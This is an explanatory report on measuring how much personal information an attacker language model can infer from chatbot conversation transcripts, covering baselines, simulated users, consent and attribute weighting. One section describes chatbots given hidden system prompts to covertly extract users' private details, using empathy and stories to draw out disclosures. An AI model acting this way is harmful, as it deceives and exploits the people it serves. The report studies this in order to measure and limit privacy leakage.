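# Measuring attribute leakage by adversarial inference on conversation transcripts

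## What the measurement is and where it came from

Attribute leakage is the exposure of personal facts through text, including text that never states them. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains on an online forum about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, inferred from it that the writer came from Melbourne. The researchers invented the comment to protect real people, but kept it close to real posts.

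The inference depends on local knowledge. Transport Victoria's road rules page *Hook turns* describes a hook turn as a right turn from the left-hand lane that helps keep intersections clear for trams. It says hook turns are most common in Melbourne's centre and inner suburbs. Cyclists in Denmark and scooter riders in Taiwan make them too, so the phrase makes Melbourne far more likely but doesn't prove it.

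Such a phrase is a cue, meaning text that makes a value more likely without stating it. An explicit disclosure names the value, as in "I live in Melbourne." An assistant can also make an explicit disclosure, for instance by writing "since you're in Melbourne" in a reply that the user doesn't correct.

Whether a remark counts as a stated value or a cue depends on the question. "I'm in my thirties" states the answer if the possible answers are decades, but is only a strong cue if they are five-year bands. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) used five-year bands and labeled ranges separately, as a category between stated values and cues.

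### The parts of the measurement

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how to sleep after a run of night shifts. She is the user, and the chatbot is the assistant under test, whose effect on what people reveal is being measured. The transcript contains both sides' messages from the finished conversation. A separate language model, the attacker model, then reads the transcript and guesses facts about her. It took no part in the conversation and cannot get more information from her.

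The "attacker" is a model standing in for anyone who might obtain the conversation later, so the term doesn't imply that someone is attacking the nurse today. Kaneko and colleagues describe this party as one who obtains the stored record and runs a language model over it, with no other data about the user.

The evaluator decides in advance which attributes the attacker has to guess. An attribute is a fact about the user with a definite value, such as occupation, age band or a health condition. The attribute set lists the chosen attributes and the values each can take. To mark a guess, the evaluator also needs the true value, which may come from a survey the user filled in, a human reader's judgement, or the profile of a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with assigned attributes.

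The measurement also uses a prior and a set of comparison conversations, both of which come from outside the tested conversations. The prior is what the attacker would guess, and how confidently, without reading any conversation. The same attacker also reads the comparison conversations, which differ from the tested ones in one chosen respect. For example, the same users might ask a different assistant the same opening questions.

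### The arithmetic

Take a hypothetical evaluation with a single attribute, occupation.

| What the attacker reads | Users whose occupation it names correctly |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 20% |
| Comparison conversations | 37% |
| Tested conversations | 46% |

The attacker reaches 20% accuracy by guessing common occupations and 46% with the tested conversations, a gain of 26 points over the prior. It would also have gained 17 of those points from the comparison conversations (37 minus 20), so in that sense that much would have leaked anyway. The remaining 9 points (46 minus 37) are the excess leakage, which is the part of the result relevant to the assistant.

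With T, C and P for success on the tested conversations, on the comparison conversations and with no conversation, the split is:

T − P = (C − P) + (T − C)

The prior, P, drops out of the last term, so an evaluator who wants only the excess leakage does not need to know P. P still matters for judging how large 9 points is.

The 9 points are a net figure. Among 1,000 users, the attacker would name 460 occupations from the tested conversations and 370 from the comparison conversations, but some of the 370 may not be among the 460. Some users may have revealed less to the tested assistant, and others more. The excess can also be negative. Kaneko and colleagues compared an assistant that could consult its memory of earlier sessions with one that could not, and with one of their four models the memory version leaked less for up to about the first half of the run. The memory version's conversations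 were shorter, so the attacker had less to read.

A claim about what "would have leaked anyway" is also only as reliable as the comparison behind it. An assistant with the same 46% could seem restrained when compared with a more inquisitive one.

### Why counting disclosures is not enough

A simpler method would be to count the attributes stated in each transcript, but the hook turn example would then score zero because it states none. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) counts in roughly this way. In its experiments, pairs of AI agents talked to each other, each holding memories about a user. A judge model marked a memory as fully revealed only if a message explicitly stated every component of it, and as partially revealed only if at least one component was stated. This suits the paper's question of whether agents pass on stored facts that are inappropriate to share in the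 situation.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a count of direct disclosures can miss by also testing what could be inferred from the same messages. In the test, an assistant with a memory of its user's life answers routine requests from other people, such as arranging a hotel or a team dinner. The researchers listed terms for each sensitive attribute ("diabetes", "diabetic", "T1D" and so on) and recorded a direct disclosure whenever a reply contained one of them. A separate model then read the reply and guessed what it revealed about the user.

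When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made no direct disclosures, but the guessing model's first guess was still right in 21.0% of cases. The direct disclosure and inference rates were 0.0% and 13.0% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.9% and 14.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The inference rates are what remained after the researchers subtracted how often the guesser named the attribute when the assistant's memory held nothing about it. They are also something of a worst case, because the researchers sampled five replies per case and counted the case as a leak if any of them gave the attribute away.

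The cues included a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, a lower-sodium meal, and a wish to be back before sundown on Friday. Unlike in a chat transcript, the assistant leaves the cues here, and the user never writes to the recipient. A keyword count fails in both settings for the same reason.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction under other names. They call what users communicate "disclosure" and what a system can recover from it "exposure". They generated 240 mental health chats in which the simulated users were told to treat personal information as private by default. Between 33% and 41% of each user's 21-attribute profile was still recoverable.

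### Why raw accuracy is not enough either

An attacker run over the transcripts picks up the cues, but its success rate alone is weak evidence about the assistant. The 46% in the worked example includes lucky guesses, facts that users would have revealed to anyone, and facts that this assistant drew out. For example, someone who asks for help with a nursing rota has revealed her occupation before the assistant writes anything.

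Data from Kaneko and colleagues illustrate how a comparison can separate what users brought with them from what the assistant's replies elicited. They counted how often a simulated user's message stated the value of an attribute. In the opening message of a session, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had access to its memory (21.2%) or not (20.5%). In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. These counts include only statements, not cues, but the same reasoning applies to an attacker's guesses. An overall rate for the memory version would have combined the two sources.

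Accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. Guessing correctly 60% of the time is not much better than chance when the attribute is a person's sex, with two options, but would be remarkable when it is which of 234 census areas they live in. Kaneko and colleagues used 24 attributes with between two and more than 200 candidate values, so they do not treat absolute accuracy as comparable across attributes and instead interpret their results through differences between conditions.

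### The Reddit experiment

Researchers were guessing people's traits from their writing long before chatbots. In this field, called author profiling, they mostly trained specialised classifiers for one or two attributes, often age and gender. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that a general-purpose language model could infer many attributes at once without being trained for the task.

The researchers took 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes. Using a fixed prompt, they gave each profile's comments to nine models and asked each model for its three best guesses at each attribute, in order. They scored the models on the 1,066 labels that the labellers had been at least "quite certain" about.

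GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. The results for first guesses varied a good deal by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

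Unlike the models, the human labellers could see which Reddit forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 did the work about 240 times faster than a person and at a hundredth of the cost, and they considered this the real change. A patient investigator could always have profiled one stranger from old posts, but could not have done the same for thousands of people.

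The 85.5% is the share GPT-4 got right among attributes that a person could already infer from the profile with some confidence, not among everything there was to know about these users. The labellers could record only what they managed to work out, so the 1,066 labels come to about two per profile, out of eight possible.

The other models' results are a reason for caution about raw accuracy. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got 51% of the labels right in its version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough gauge of its size) and 66% in its version with 70 billion. Accuracy on the same comments therefore ranges from 51% to 85.5%, depending only on which model is used.

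The experiment also involved no assistant, since the Reddit users were writing to each other. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) later reran the method on synthetic forum comments, again with no assistant in the discussions. Using the newer GPT-4o, it got 88.7% under marking rules that accepted some coarser answers. An attacker can evidently score close to 90% on text that no chatbot helped to elicit.

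Staab and colleagues also tested how much of GPT-4's success came from cues. They ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that blanked out places, names, organisations, dates, ages and other details it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool may have missed some mentions, so some of the remaining 55% may not be inference from cues. But the pattern across difficulty levels also suggests that GPT-4 was using cues. Anonymising lowered its accuracy by 41.1 points on the labels that humans had rated easiest, which mostly came from near-explicit statements, and by 7.7 points on the hardest.

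Attackers have since become stronger, only partly because of better models. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) splits the work among several cooperating components. With only the fact-extraction component, GPT-4 reached 72% and GPT-5 reached 75%. Adding planning and retrieval components raised these scores to 84% and 88%, a larger gain than switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

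Other work tries to infer names rather than attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave web-searching agents descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed, and the agents correctly named 226 of them. These users had publicly linked their real identities, which probably makes them easier to identify than most. The researchers also tested transcripts that Anthropic had published of scientists talking to an AI interviewer, and judged that the agent identified nine of 33 scientists. This second result is closer to the subject of this report because the text is one side of a conversation with an AI.

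### Two adversaries

Staab and colleagues described two threats, and measuring an assistant's leakage draws on both.

One adversary only reads a collection of texts, such as scraped forum posts or leaked chat logs, and has no influence over what people wrote. It puts each text t into a fixed prompt and gives the prompt to a language model, which returns a list of attributes, each paired with a guessed value. All the Reddit results use this kind of adversary.

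The other adversary also steers the conversation. It runs a chatbot and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the user does not see. The prompt contains a public task, such as being a helpful travel assistant, and a hidden task, extracting private information, which the user must not discover if the attack is to work. After each user message, the chatbot writes a note of what it has inferred so far, which only the operator sees, and a reply to the user. It can word the reply so that the user's next answer fills a gap in the note.

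The researchers tested the steering adversary only on simulated users, for ethical reasons. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, later tested the idea on 502 real people, randomly assigning each to one of twelve chatbots. The chatbots instructed to collect personal details drew out significantly more than those with ordinary instructions. Chatbots that offered empathy and shared short stories of their own were among the most effective, and participants rated them about as harmless as the ordinary ones in many respects. Asking users whether an assistant is prying is therefore a poor substitute for examining what they told it.

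A transcript attacker is a reading adversary used to test whether an assistant behaves like a steering adversary. The attacker model reads each conversation only after it has ended, so it cannot influence what is said. If it infers more about people from conversations with the assistant under test than from the comparison conversations, then something about that assistant led people to reveal more. The evaluator does not need to see the system prompt or catch the assistant asking an improper question.

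This can also happen when the assistant has no hidden task. Kaneko and colleagues studied a support assistant whose instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged finding out about users. In all four models they tried, giving the assistant access to its own memory still let an attacker infer more by the later sessions. The assistant would mention or take for granted something from an earlier session, and the user would confirm it or let it pass.

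## Obtaining conversations from people whose attributes are known

An evaluator needs a transcript from each user and the true value of every attribute in the set. Transcripts alone are easy to find. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had shared through public links. They used a language model to check the users' messages in the 100,342 conversations they could analyse, and it flagged private information in 8,131 (8.1%). Locations made up about two fifths of the findings, profile details such as names, jobs and family about a quarter, and health details less than 4%.

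These logs don't record users' true attributes, because nobody surveyed the users. If a conversation names no occupation and the attacker guesses "nurse", there is no way to check the guess. Even a stated fact may be about someone else, since some of the names in the messages belonged to third parties. The researchers checked the model against three privacy experts on 200 conversations, and it agreed with the majority in 77.5% of cases. But the experts judged whether a conversation disclosed something private, not whether an attacker had guessed the user's age correctly.

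Readers' labels, surveys and simulated users can each fill this gap, but they differ in cost and in how they bias the score.

| Source of the true values | Choice of assistant | Main cost | Likely effect on the attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers label existing text | None | Hours of careful reading | Too high, because only attributes that a reader could infer get a label |
| Users donate logs and answer a survey | None, for past conversations | Recruitment, payment and data protection | Depends on who donates and what they remove |
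| A language model plays users with assigned profiles | Free | Computing, plus checks against real people | Too high or too low, depending on how much the model hints |

### Labels from readers

In the Reddit experiment, Staab and colleagues did the labelling themselves, which took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. They gave each label two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to infer. Dropping the labels with a certainty below 3 reduced the total from 1,184 to 1,066.

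The final labels cover about a quarter of the 4,160 true values (eight for each of 520 people), and the coverage is uneven. Before the cut there were 311 labels for sex but only 50 for place of birth. GPT-4's 92.7% accuracy on place of birth therefore applies only to the fewer than one in ten users whose birthplace a reader could work out.

GPT-4's overall accuracy of 85.5% comes to about 911 correct guesses. If a survey had supplied all 4,160 values, those 911 would have been 22% of the total. GPT-4 would also have got some of the others right, through luck or cues that the readers missed. Its accuracy on the full set would therefore have been above 22%, but we cannot calculate how far above from the data. The researchers also drew the comments from 381 forums that they considered likely to contain personal information, which makes the profiles more revealing than average.

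A reader's label is also a guess. If the reader and the attacker both assume that a writer interested in engines is a man, the attacker's answer counts as correct even when the writer is a woman. Survey answers don't have this problem, and they are available even when the text doesn't reveal the attribute.

Labels from readers are particularly risky for comparing assistants. If readers can label 300 attributes in one assistant's transcripts and 200 in another's, and the attacker gets 85% right in both, the measured excess leakage is zero, even though the attacker correctly inferred 255 attributes from the first set and only 170 from the second. Such labels are more useful for comparing attackers on the same text, because every attacker is scored on the same attributes.

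### Donated logs with a survey

ChatGPT users can export their entire conversation history, and researchers can ask them to donate it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses conversations donated this way. The researchers recruited 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria through the crowd-work platform Clickworker. Participants uploaded 202,590 conversations and answered a short survey, which supplied true values only for age, gender and country of residence.

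Users also give the answers on a single day, but their conversations may go back years. A user who has just moved into a new age band will have written most of the messages while in the old one, so an attacker that correctly infers the old band from those messages will be marked wrong.

Donors differ from other users, too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which also relies on Clickworker donors, limits its conclusions to active, digitally literate users whom that platform can reach. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their logs from the companion chatbot service Character.AI with survey participants who did not. People who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, and heavier users were less likely to. An attacker would probably do better on the donors' logs than on typical users' logs, although donors could redact sensitive passages before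 uploading.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Its researchers already had ChatGPT usage data for 767 people, 425 of whom later donated their history on the research platform Prolific. The donors and the other 342 had the same median ChatGPT use, 1.18 messages a day. But everyone in the comparison was already an established ChatGPT user in a research cohort, and the comparison measured how much they used ChatGPT, not how much they told it.

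Researchers usually also remove some information from the logs. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* automatically replaced details such as names and locations with generic placeholders. This protects donors but removes explicit disclosures and some cues, so an attacker's score on the cleaned logs understates how much it could infer from the originals.

Past logs also come from whichever assistant the donor used. People who chose ChatGPT may differ from people who chose another assistant, and may ask for different things, so a difference in leakage between two sets of logs may not be due to the assistants.

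An evaluator can instead recruit people to chat during the study. Participants in *ThoughtTrace* (2026) completed two tasks with an AI chatbot and then reported their age, gender, education and occupation. With this design, the evaluator can assign assistants at random, as Zhan and colleagues did with their 502 participants. But people who know researchers will read the conversation may hold back things they would tell a chatbot at home.

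### Building simulated users

With simulated users, the evaluator can choose both the attributes and the assistant. The user model's prompt contains a profile and instructions for playing that person. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, the prompt also contained the attributes of the user's household members and a summary of what the user had said in earlier sessions.

A language model wrote one request per session for each profile before any conversation took place. The researchers regenerated any request that would have changed a fixed attribute, such as one about moving house. They used the same requests with every version of the assistant, so the conversations could differ only in how they unfolded. The 300 profiles, with 80 sessions each, produced 24,000 conversations per version of each assistant, far more than most studies could afford to collect from people.

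The instructions about disclosure largely determine what the attacker will find. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, told their simulated users to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without explicitly revealing the attributes. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, consists of forum comments instead of chats with an assistant, but the steps would be much the same for either:

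1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with the eight attributes from the Reddit experiment, and a description of how that person would probably write. The researchers checked the profiles by hand.
2. Simulated users decided which of 103 discussion threads interested them and took turns commenting. Before finalising a comment, the model reasoned about whether it fitted the profile and writing style.
3. GPT-4 marked which attributes a reader could infer from each of the 7,823 comments, and a person reviewed and corrected the marks.

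The researchers then showed 40 people a mixture of SynthPAI comments and real Reddit comments. The participants told them apart 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They judged 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be real. The synthetic comments evidently look human when read one at a time, but the test doesn't show whether they reveal as much about their authors as real comments do.

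As an attacker, GPT-4 was 76% accurate on SynthPAI, about 10 points below its result on the real Reddit data. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or location outright, which they had instructed their simulated users not to do. The attackers ranked in the same order on both datasets, so SynthPAI seems better suited to comparing attackers than to estimating how much real people reveal.

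SynthPAI has the same selection problem as the Reddit labels, even though all 2,400 true values in its 300 profiles were known in advance. The researchers kept only the 1,110 that a person had judged inferable from the comments and had inferred correctly. An evaluator who wants to know how much a conversation exposes should score all 2,400.

### How simulated users distort the score

A simulated user can hint too much. The conversations in *IP-Dialog* (2025), by Peng, Wang and colleagues, are an extreme case. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote one exchange to convey each attribute, checked whether the attribute was recognisable, and revised or replaced the exchange until it was. The finished histories average 223 words and convey about four attributes, or one every 52 words, which is more often than most people would reveal them when asking for help with an everyday task.

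Peng and colleagues found that people were worse at inferring the attributes than GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers credit the models' reading comprehension, attention to detail and wider knowledge. But GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had also written the dialogues and kept only exchanges in which it could detect the attribute. Claude's success suggests that habits peculiar to GPT-4o don't fully explain the result, though models from different developers may still hint at attributes in similar ways. As with SynthPAI, people could hardly tell the dialogues from human ones (52.2% correct), and the researchers acknowledge that the dialogues may still differ from real conversations.

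Stereotypes can inflate the score even when the amount of hinting is realistic. A model playing a 70-year-old woman might mention knitting and grandchildren, and an attacker with the same associations would then guess correctly. Real people fit these stereotypes less well. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found that their attacker misidentified half of the women in a group of real ChatGPT users as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men.

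A profile is also a poor guide to how willing someone is to share information. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine models predict how 1,000 real participants in earlier studies had answered questions about sharing their data. Even with the participants' attitudes and experience of AI in the prompt, the best model matched only 40.4% of the answers, compared with 36.3% without any information about them. Demographic details, which make up most of a typical simulated profile, helped least on their own, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. The study tested predictions of survey answers rather than of what people share in conversations.

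*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulators behaved when they brought the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same customer-service agent. The simulators tended to be wordier, more polite and more cooperative, and to give all their details at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

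Simulated users who give details at once could hide a difference between assistants. In the earlier worked example, the attacker named 46% of occupations from the tested conversations and 37% from the comparison conversations, an excess of 9 points. Suppose a random half of the simulated users state their occupation in their opening message. The attacker gets all of those right with either assistant, so its success rates rise to 73% and 68.5%, and the excess falls to 4.5 points even though the assistants have not changed.

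A simulated user that cooperates too much could have the opposite effect. If one assistant asks many personal questions and the simulated user answers them all, the excess will be larger than it would be with people who ignore some. An evaluator can't assume these two errors cancel out.

Real users can also disclose information late in a conversation. In the longest conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter of the user's messages. This may be because trust had grown, or because the task didn't require specifics until then. A simulated user who reveals everything at the start gives the assistant little chance to affect the result.

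### Checks on the simulation

Better prompting doesn't reliably make simulators more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about real users. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

Profiles drawn from real survey records, such as the census data Kaneko and colleagues used, contain combinations of attributes that occur in real people. IP-Dialog instead drew each value at random and ruled out only unrealistic combinations, such as a retired child. The model can still portray a realistic profile as a stereotype.

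Using different models for the user and the attacker reduces the risk that the attacker's guesses rely on patterns specific to the user model. When Staab and colleagues simulated their steering chatbot, GPT-4 played both the users and the chatbot that guessed their attributes. The chatbot was right 59.2% of the time, but the experiment cannot show how much of that accuracy came from using the same model in both roles. Kaneko and colleagues used a user model from a different developer than the attackers, and repeated the experiment with a second user model. The effect of memory appeared both times, and again in a pilot with eight people.

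Researchers disagree about how much human checking is necessary. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Zhou and colleagues consider agreement between several simulators helpful but not enough to support claims about real users. They recommend running the full evaluation with simulators, having people complete a smaller set of tasks, and reporting whether the main conclusions hold. This caution seems justified for leakage, which depends directly on what users choose to reveal. The human sample should be large enough to show whether the difference between the assistants has the same direction and roughly the same size with people as with simulators.

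### Consent and handling the data

Simulated conversations expose no real user, so researchers can publish them for others to check. Real conversations are harder to handle, even when they are already public. The users in *Chatbot Confessions* created the sharing links themselves, but the backlash when the conversations appeared in search engines suggests that many had not understood how visible their conversations would be. They also had not agreed to take part in research.

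The researchers replaced details such as email addresses and phone numbers with coded placeholders before the analysis, and ran the model on their own secure machines. They read only the 200 validation conversations, and planned to publish no conversations and to delete the whole collection after the study. Staab and colleagues likewise kept the Reddit profiles private and released 525 synthetic examples instead. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun either analysis on the original data.

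Donation lets researchers obtain proper consent and limit what they receive. A ChatGPT export includes a file with the user's name, email address and phone number, which *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) deliberately did not collect. Donors should know that a model will try to guess things they never stated, since agreeing to share a conversation does not obviously cover that. The other people they mention in their chats will not have given consent.

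These precautions can lower the measured leakage. Mollaeefar and colleagues sent nothing to outside companies, so they used an open model with 20 billion parameters that could run on a single graphics card. An evaluator who follows the same rule is limited to models that run on local hardware, which may infer less than a stronger model would.

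## Choosing the attributes and the possible answers

The evaluator has to decide which attributes the attacker will guess, and this choice can change the score a great deal. In the mental health chats of Wang and colleagues, the attacker's first guesses recovered 33% of each user's 21 attributes on average. The figure is 50% for the nine health attributes alone and 20% for the other twelve, such as age, occupation and region.

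Wang and colleagues chose attributes partly because earlier work had shown that text can reveal them. An evaluator who chooses this way will probably find more leakage than one who lists everything a person might want to keep private.

When the aim is to compare assistants, easy attributes can instead lower the average excess leakage. Suppose an assistant's excess leakage is 9 points on occupation, and the evaluator adds two attributes that nearly all users reveal to any assistant. The excess on those two is close to zero, so the average falls to about 3 points. Attributes that never come up also lower the average. For example, Wang and colleagues included pregnancy, but the attacker made no guess about it in any of the 240 chats.

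### The 24 census attributes

Kaneko and colleagues took the values of each simulated user from one respondent to the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. Eight of their attributes come from the Reddit experiment, with marital status in place of relationship status. They added sixteen more, mostly about work, household and housing, but also race, disability and health insurance. A selection shows how much the attributes differ:

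| Attribute | Possible answers | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male, female | 2 |
| Health insurance | Covered, not covered | 2 |
| Employment status | Employed, unemployed, not in the labour force | 3 |
| Marital status | Married, widowed, divorced, separated, never married | 5 |
| Age | Five-year bands | 12 |
| Personal income | $10,000 bands | 16 |
| Household income | $10,000 bands | 26 |
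| Place of birth | US state or foreign country | 87 |
| Occupation | Detailed census category | 152 |
| Location | Census area of residence | 234 |

The researchers left out language spoken at home and English proficiency because all the conversations were in English. They also left out eight items that the survey records for only part of the population, such as the subject of a person's degree. Asking the attacker to guess a user's degree subject would have revealed that the user had a degree.

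### How finely to divide the answers

Suppose a user is 34 and the attacker guesses 36. The guess counts as correct with ten-year age bands (30 to 39) but not with five-year bands (30 to 34 and 35 to 39).

The width of the age bands can also hide a difference between assistants. If one assistant's transcripts show only that users are in their thirties, and another's show whether they are in their early or late thirties, ten-year bands would make the two assistants look equal. One-year bands might hide the difference too, because the attacker would usually guess wrong for both. Kaneko and colleagues chose their bands using 30 development profiles that they excluded from the results.

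Another option is partial credit. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers on synthetic social media accounts and gave more credit for more specific correct guesses. For location, the levels were country, province, city, district and address. This keeps information that a single set of bands loses, but someone has to decide how much credit a correct city should get compared with a correct address.

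The number of possible answers matters even more when the attacker has several guesses. Wang and colleagues allowed three guesses at a user's level of psychological distress, which has only three possible values. The first guess was right in 64.8% of cases. One of the three was right in 99.6%, but that figure would have been nearly as high whatever the users had written.

### Lists and free answers

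Kaneko and colleagues' attacker had to choose each answer from a list or reply "undetermined". For location, place of birth and occupation, the list contained only values that occurred among the 300 profiles. The 234 areas average fewer than five per state, so an attacker that had worked out the state could pick the right area about a fifth of the time by guessing. Someone who obtained the record in real life would not have such a short list.

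The researchers used the same lists of possible answers for the assistant with memory and the one without, so the lists did not favour either. Short lists could still have widened the gap in the attacker's accuracy between the two. If memory helps the attacker find a user's state more often, the attacker can turn more of those partial successes into correct answers when the list is short.

Huang and colleagues gave their attacker no list to choose from. It could make up to three guesses in its own words, and they told it to name the private fact behind a request, not the request itself. This is harder than answering a yes-or-no question such as whether the user has diabetes. A coin toss would answer that question correctly half the time, and the question also hints at why someone might want a mini-fridge for medication. Without the question, the attacker has to come up with diabetes on its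 own.

Whether the adversary should choose from a list of possible answers or answer freely depends on who might obtain the transcript. An insurer looking for particular conditions would already have a list, while a curious colleague might not know what to look for. Free answers also require someone to judge whether "blood sugar problems" counts as diabetes. Scores from the two formats are not comparable, even on the same transcripts.

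### Attributes that overlap

A user who writes "my wife and our two kids" reveals their marital status, number of children and household type, and largely reveals their household size. An evaluation that gives all four attributes equal weight counts this one remark four times. Personal and household income also overlap, especially for people who live alone.

Kaneko and colleagues reduced the weight of attributes that overlap with others, in three steps:

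1. For each pair of attributes, a and b, they calculated r = 2I(a, b) / (H(a) + H(b)). H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an attribute is on its own. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 for unrelated attributes and 1 if each fully determines the other.
2. For each attribute, they added up its r with the other 23 and calculated a raw weight, q = 1 / (1 + the sum).
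3. They divided each raw weight by the total of all 24, so that the final weights add up to 1.

Suppose a set of attributes contains two incomes and place of birth, with r equal to 0.6 between the incomes and 0 for the other pairs. The raw weights are 1/1.6 = 0.625 for each income and 1 for place of birth, so the final weights are about 28%, 28% and 44%.

Suppose an assistant has an excess leakage of 12 points on both income attributes and none on place of birth. The plain average is 8 points and the weighted average is 6.7. If the two incomes always matched, the weights would be 25%, 25% and 50%, and the weighted average would be 6 points, the same as if the set had only one income attribute.

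The researchers calculated the weights from census records before looking at any guesses, so they could not have adjusted the weights to suit the results. But the weights correct only for overlap. They don't account for how much harder it is to guess location than sex, or that a disability may be more sensitive than the number of cars in a household.

### An average that reverses

Suppose two assistants have the following excess leakage, in percentage points, on three attributes:

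| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 16 | 4 |
| Sex | 2 | 9 |
| Location | 3 | 10 |
| **Average of all three** | **7.0** | **7.7** |
| **Average without location** | **9.0** | **6.5** |

B leaks more when the average includes location, and A leaks more when it does not, even though neither assistant has changed. The evaluator might have a good reason to drop location, for instance if both assistants need it to do their job.

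A small change in the weights reverses the order. A's excess is 12 points higher than B's on occupation and 7 points lower on each of the other two attributes. With equal weights, occupation carries 33% of the total and B has the higher average. A has the higher average when occupation carries more than 7/19, or about 37%.

### Weighting by sensitivity

An evaluator might weight each attribute by how much harm its disclosure could do. If location counts three times as much as the other two attributes, because a stalker could use it, A scores 5.4 and B scores 8.6. If occupation counts three times as much, because users fear their employers, A scores 10.6 and B scores 6.2. Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting weights rank A and B in opposite orders.

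Researchers have set such weights in different ways. *What Your Posts Reveal* uses weights from 1 to 5 that depend on the attribute's value and the person's situation, so a minority sexual orientation can count for more than heterosexuality. *GapLeak* (2026), a test of AI agents that use websites, also uses weights from 1 to 5 but sets them by category of information in each scenario. *SA-ADP* (2025), which concerns protecting personal data during model training, combines a data type's rarity, which the researchers chose to emphasise, with its legal status and a language model's estimate of how easily someone could link it to other data.

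All of these methods require a judgement about what matters. Whoever introduces the weights should have to justify them, since a developer whose assistant leaks occupations has an interest in giving occupation a low weight. The people whose information is at stake are better placed to judge the harm. A survey could collect their views, though the average opinion would underrate the danger of a leaked occupation to someone such as an undercover police officer.

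The unweighted result should therefore appear next to any weighted one. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes both. If the weighted leakage rate is much higher than the unweighted one, most of what the agent leaks is sensitive.

The two kinds of score can also rank attackers differently. When Peng, Huang and colleagues removed the step in which their attacker checked its evidence, its plain accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.74 but its weighted score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Part of that fall came from the guesses becoming vaguer, because the weighted score takes into account how specific a guess is as well as how sensitive the attribute is.

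### Rare values

Even the result for a single attribute can hide a different result for a minority of users. In one of Kaneko and colleagues' conditions, the assistant had access to its memory and the simulated users were told not to state their attributes. When the assistant touched on health insurance and the user did not decline to discuss it, the attacker's next guess was right for 90% of insured users but only 27% of uninsured ones. When the user did decline, the figures were 71% and 41%.

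At these rates, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, of whom 100 are uninsured, the attacker is right about 837 people if nobody declines, including 27 of the uninsured. If everybody declines, it is right about 680, including 41 of the uninsured. The attacker therefore finds more of the people with something to hide when everybody declines, even though the drop in its overall accuracy from 84% to 68% looks like better privacy.

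The simulated users chose when to decline, so these figures don't prove that declining caused the change. But the pattern was similar for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income. For attributes like these, the evaluator should report the attacker's success separately for each value.

That requires enough people with the rare values. Kaneko and colleagues drew a representative pool of 100,000 census records, then picked 300 that covered the possible values as evenly as they could, so an average over those 300 no longer describes the general population.

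### Attributes in combination

Facts that don't identify anyone on their own can identify someone when combined. For example, a town of 50,000 adults might have 1,000 nurses, 100 of them men, with four of those men in their early sixties. Knowing that a person is a nurse, male and in his early sixties would then narrow the possibilities to four people.

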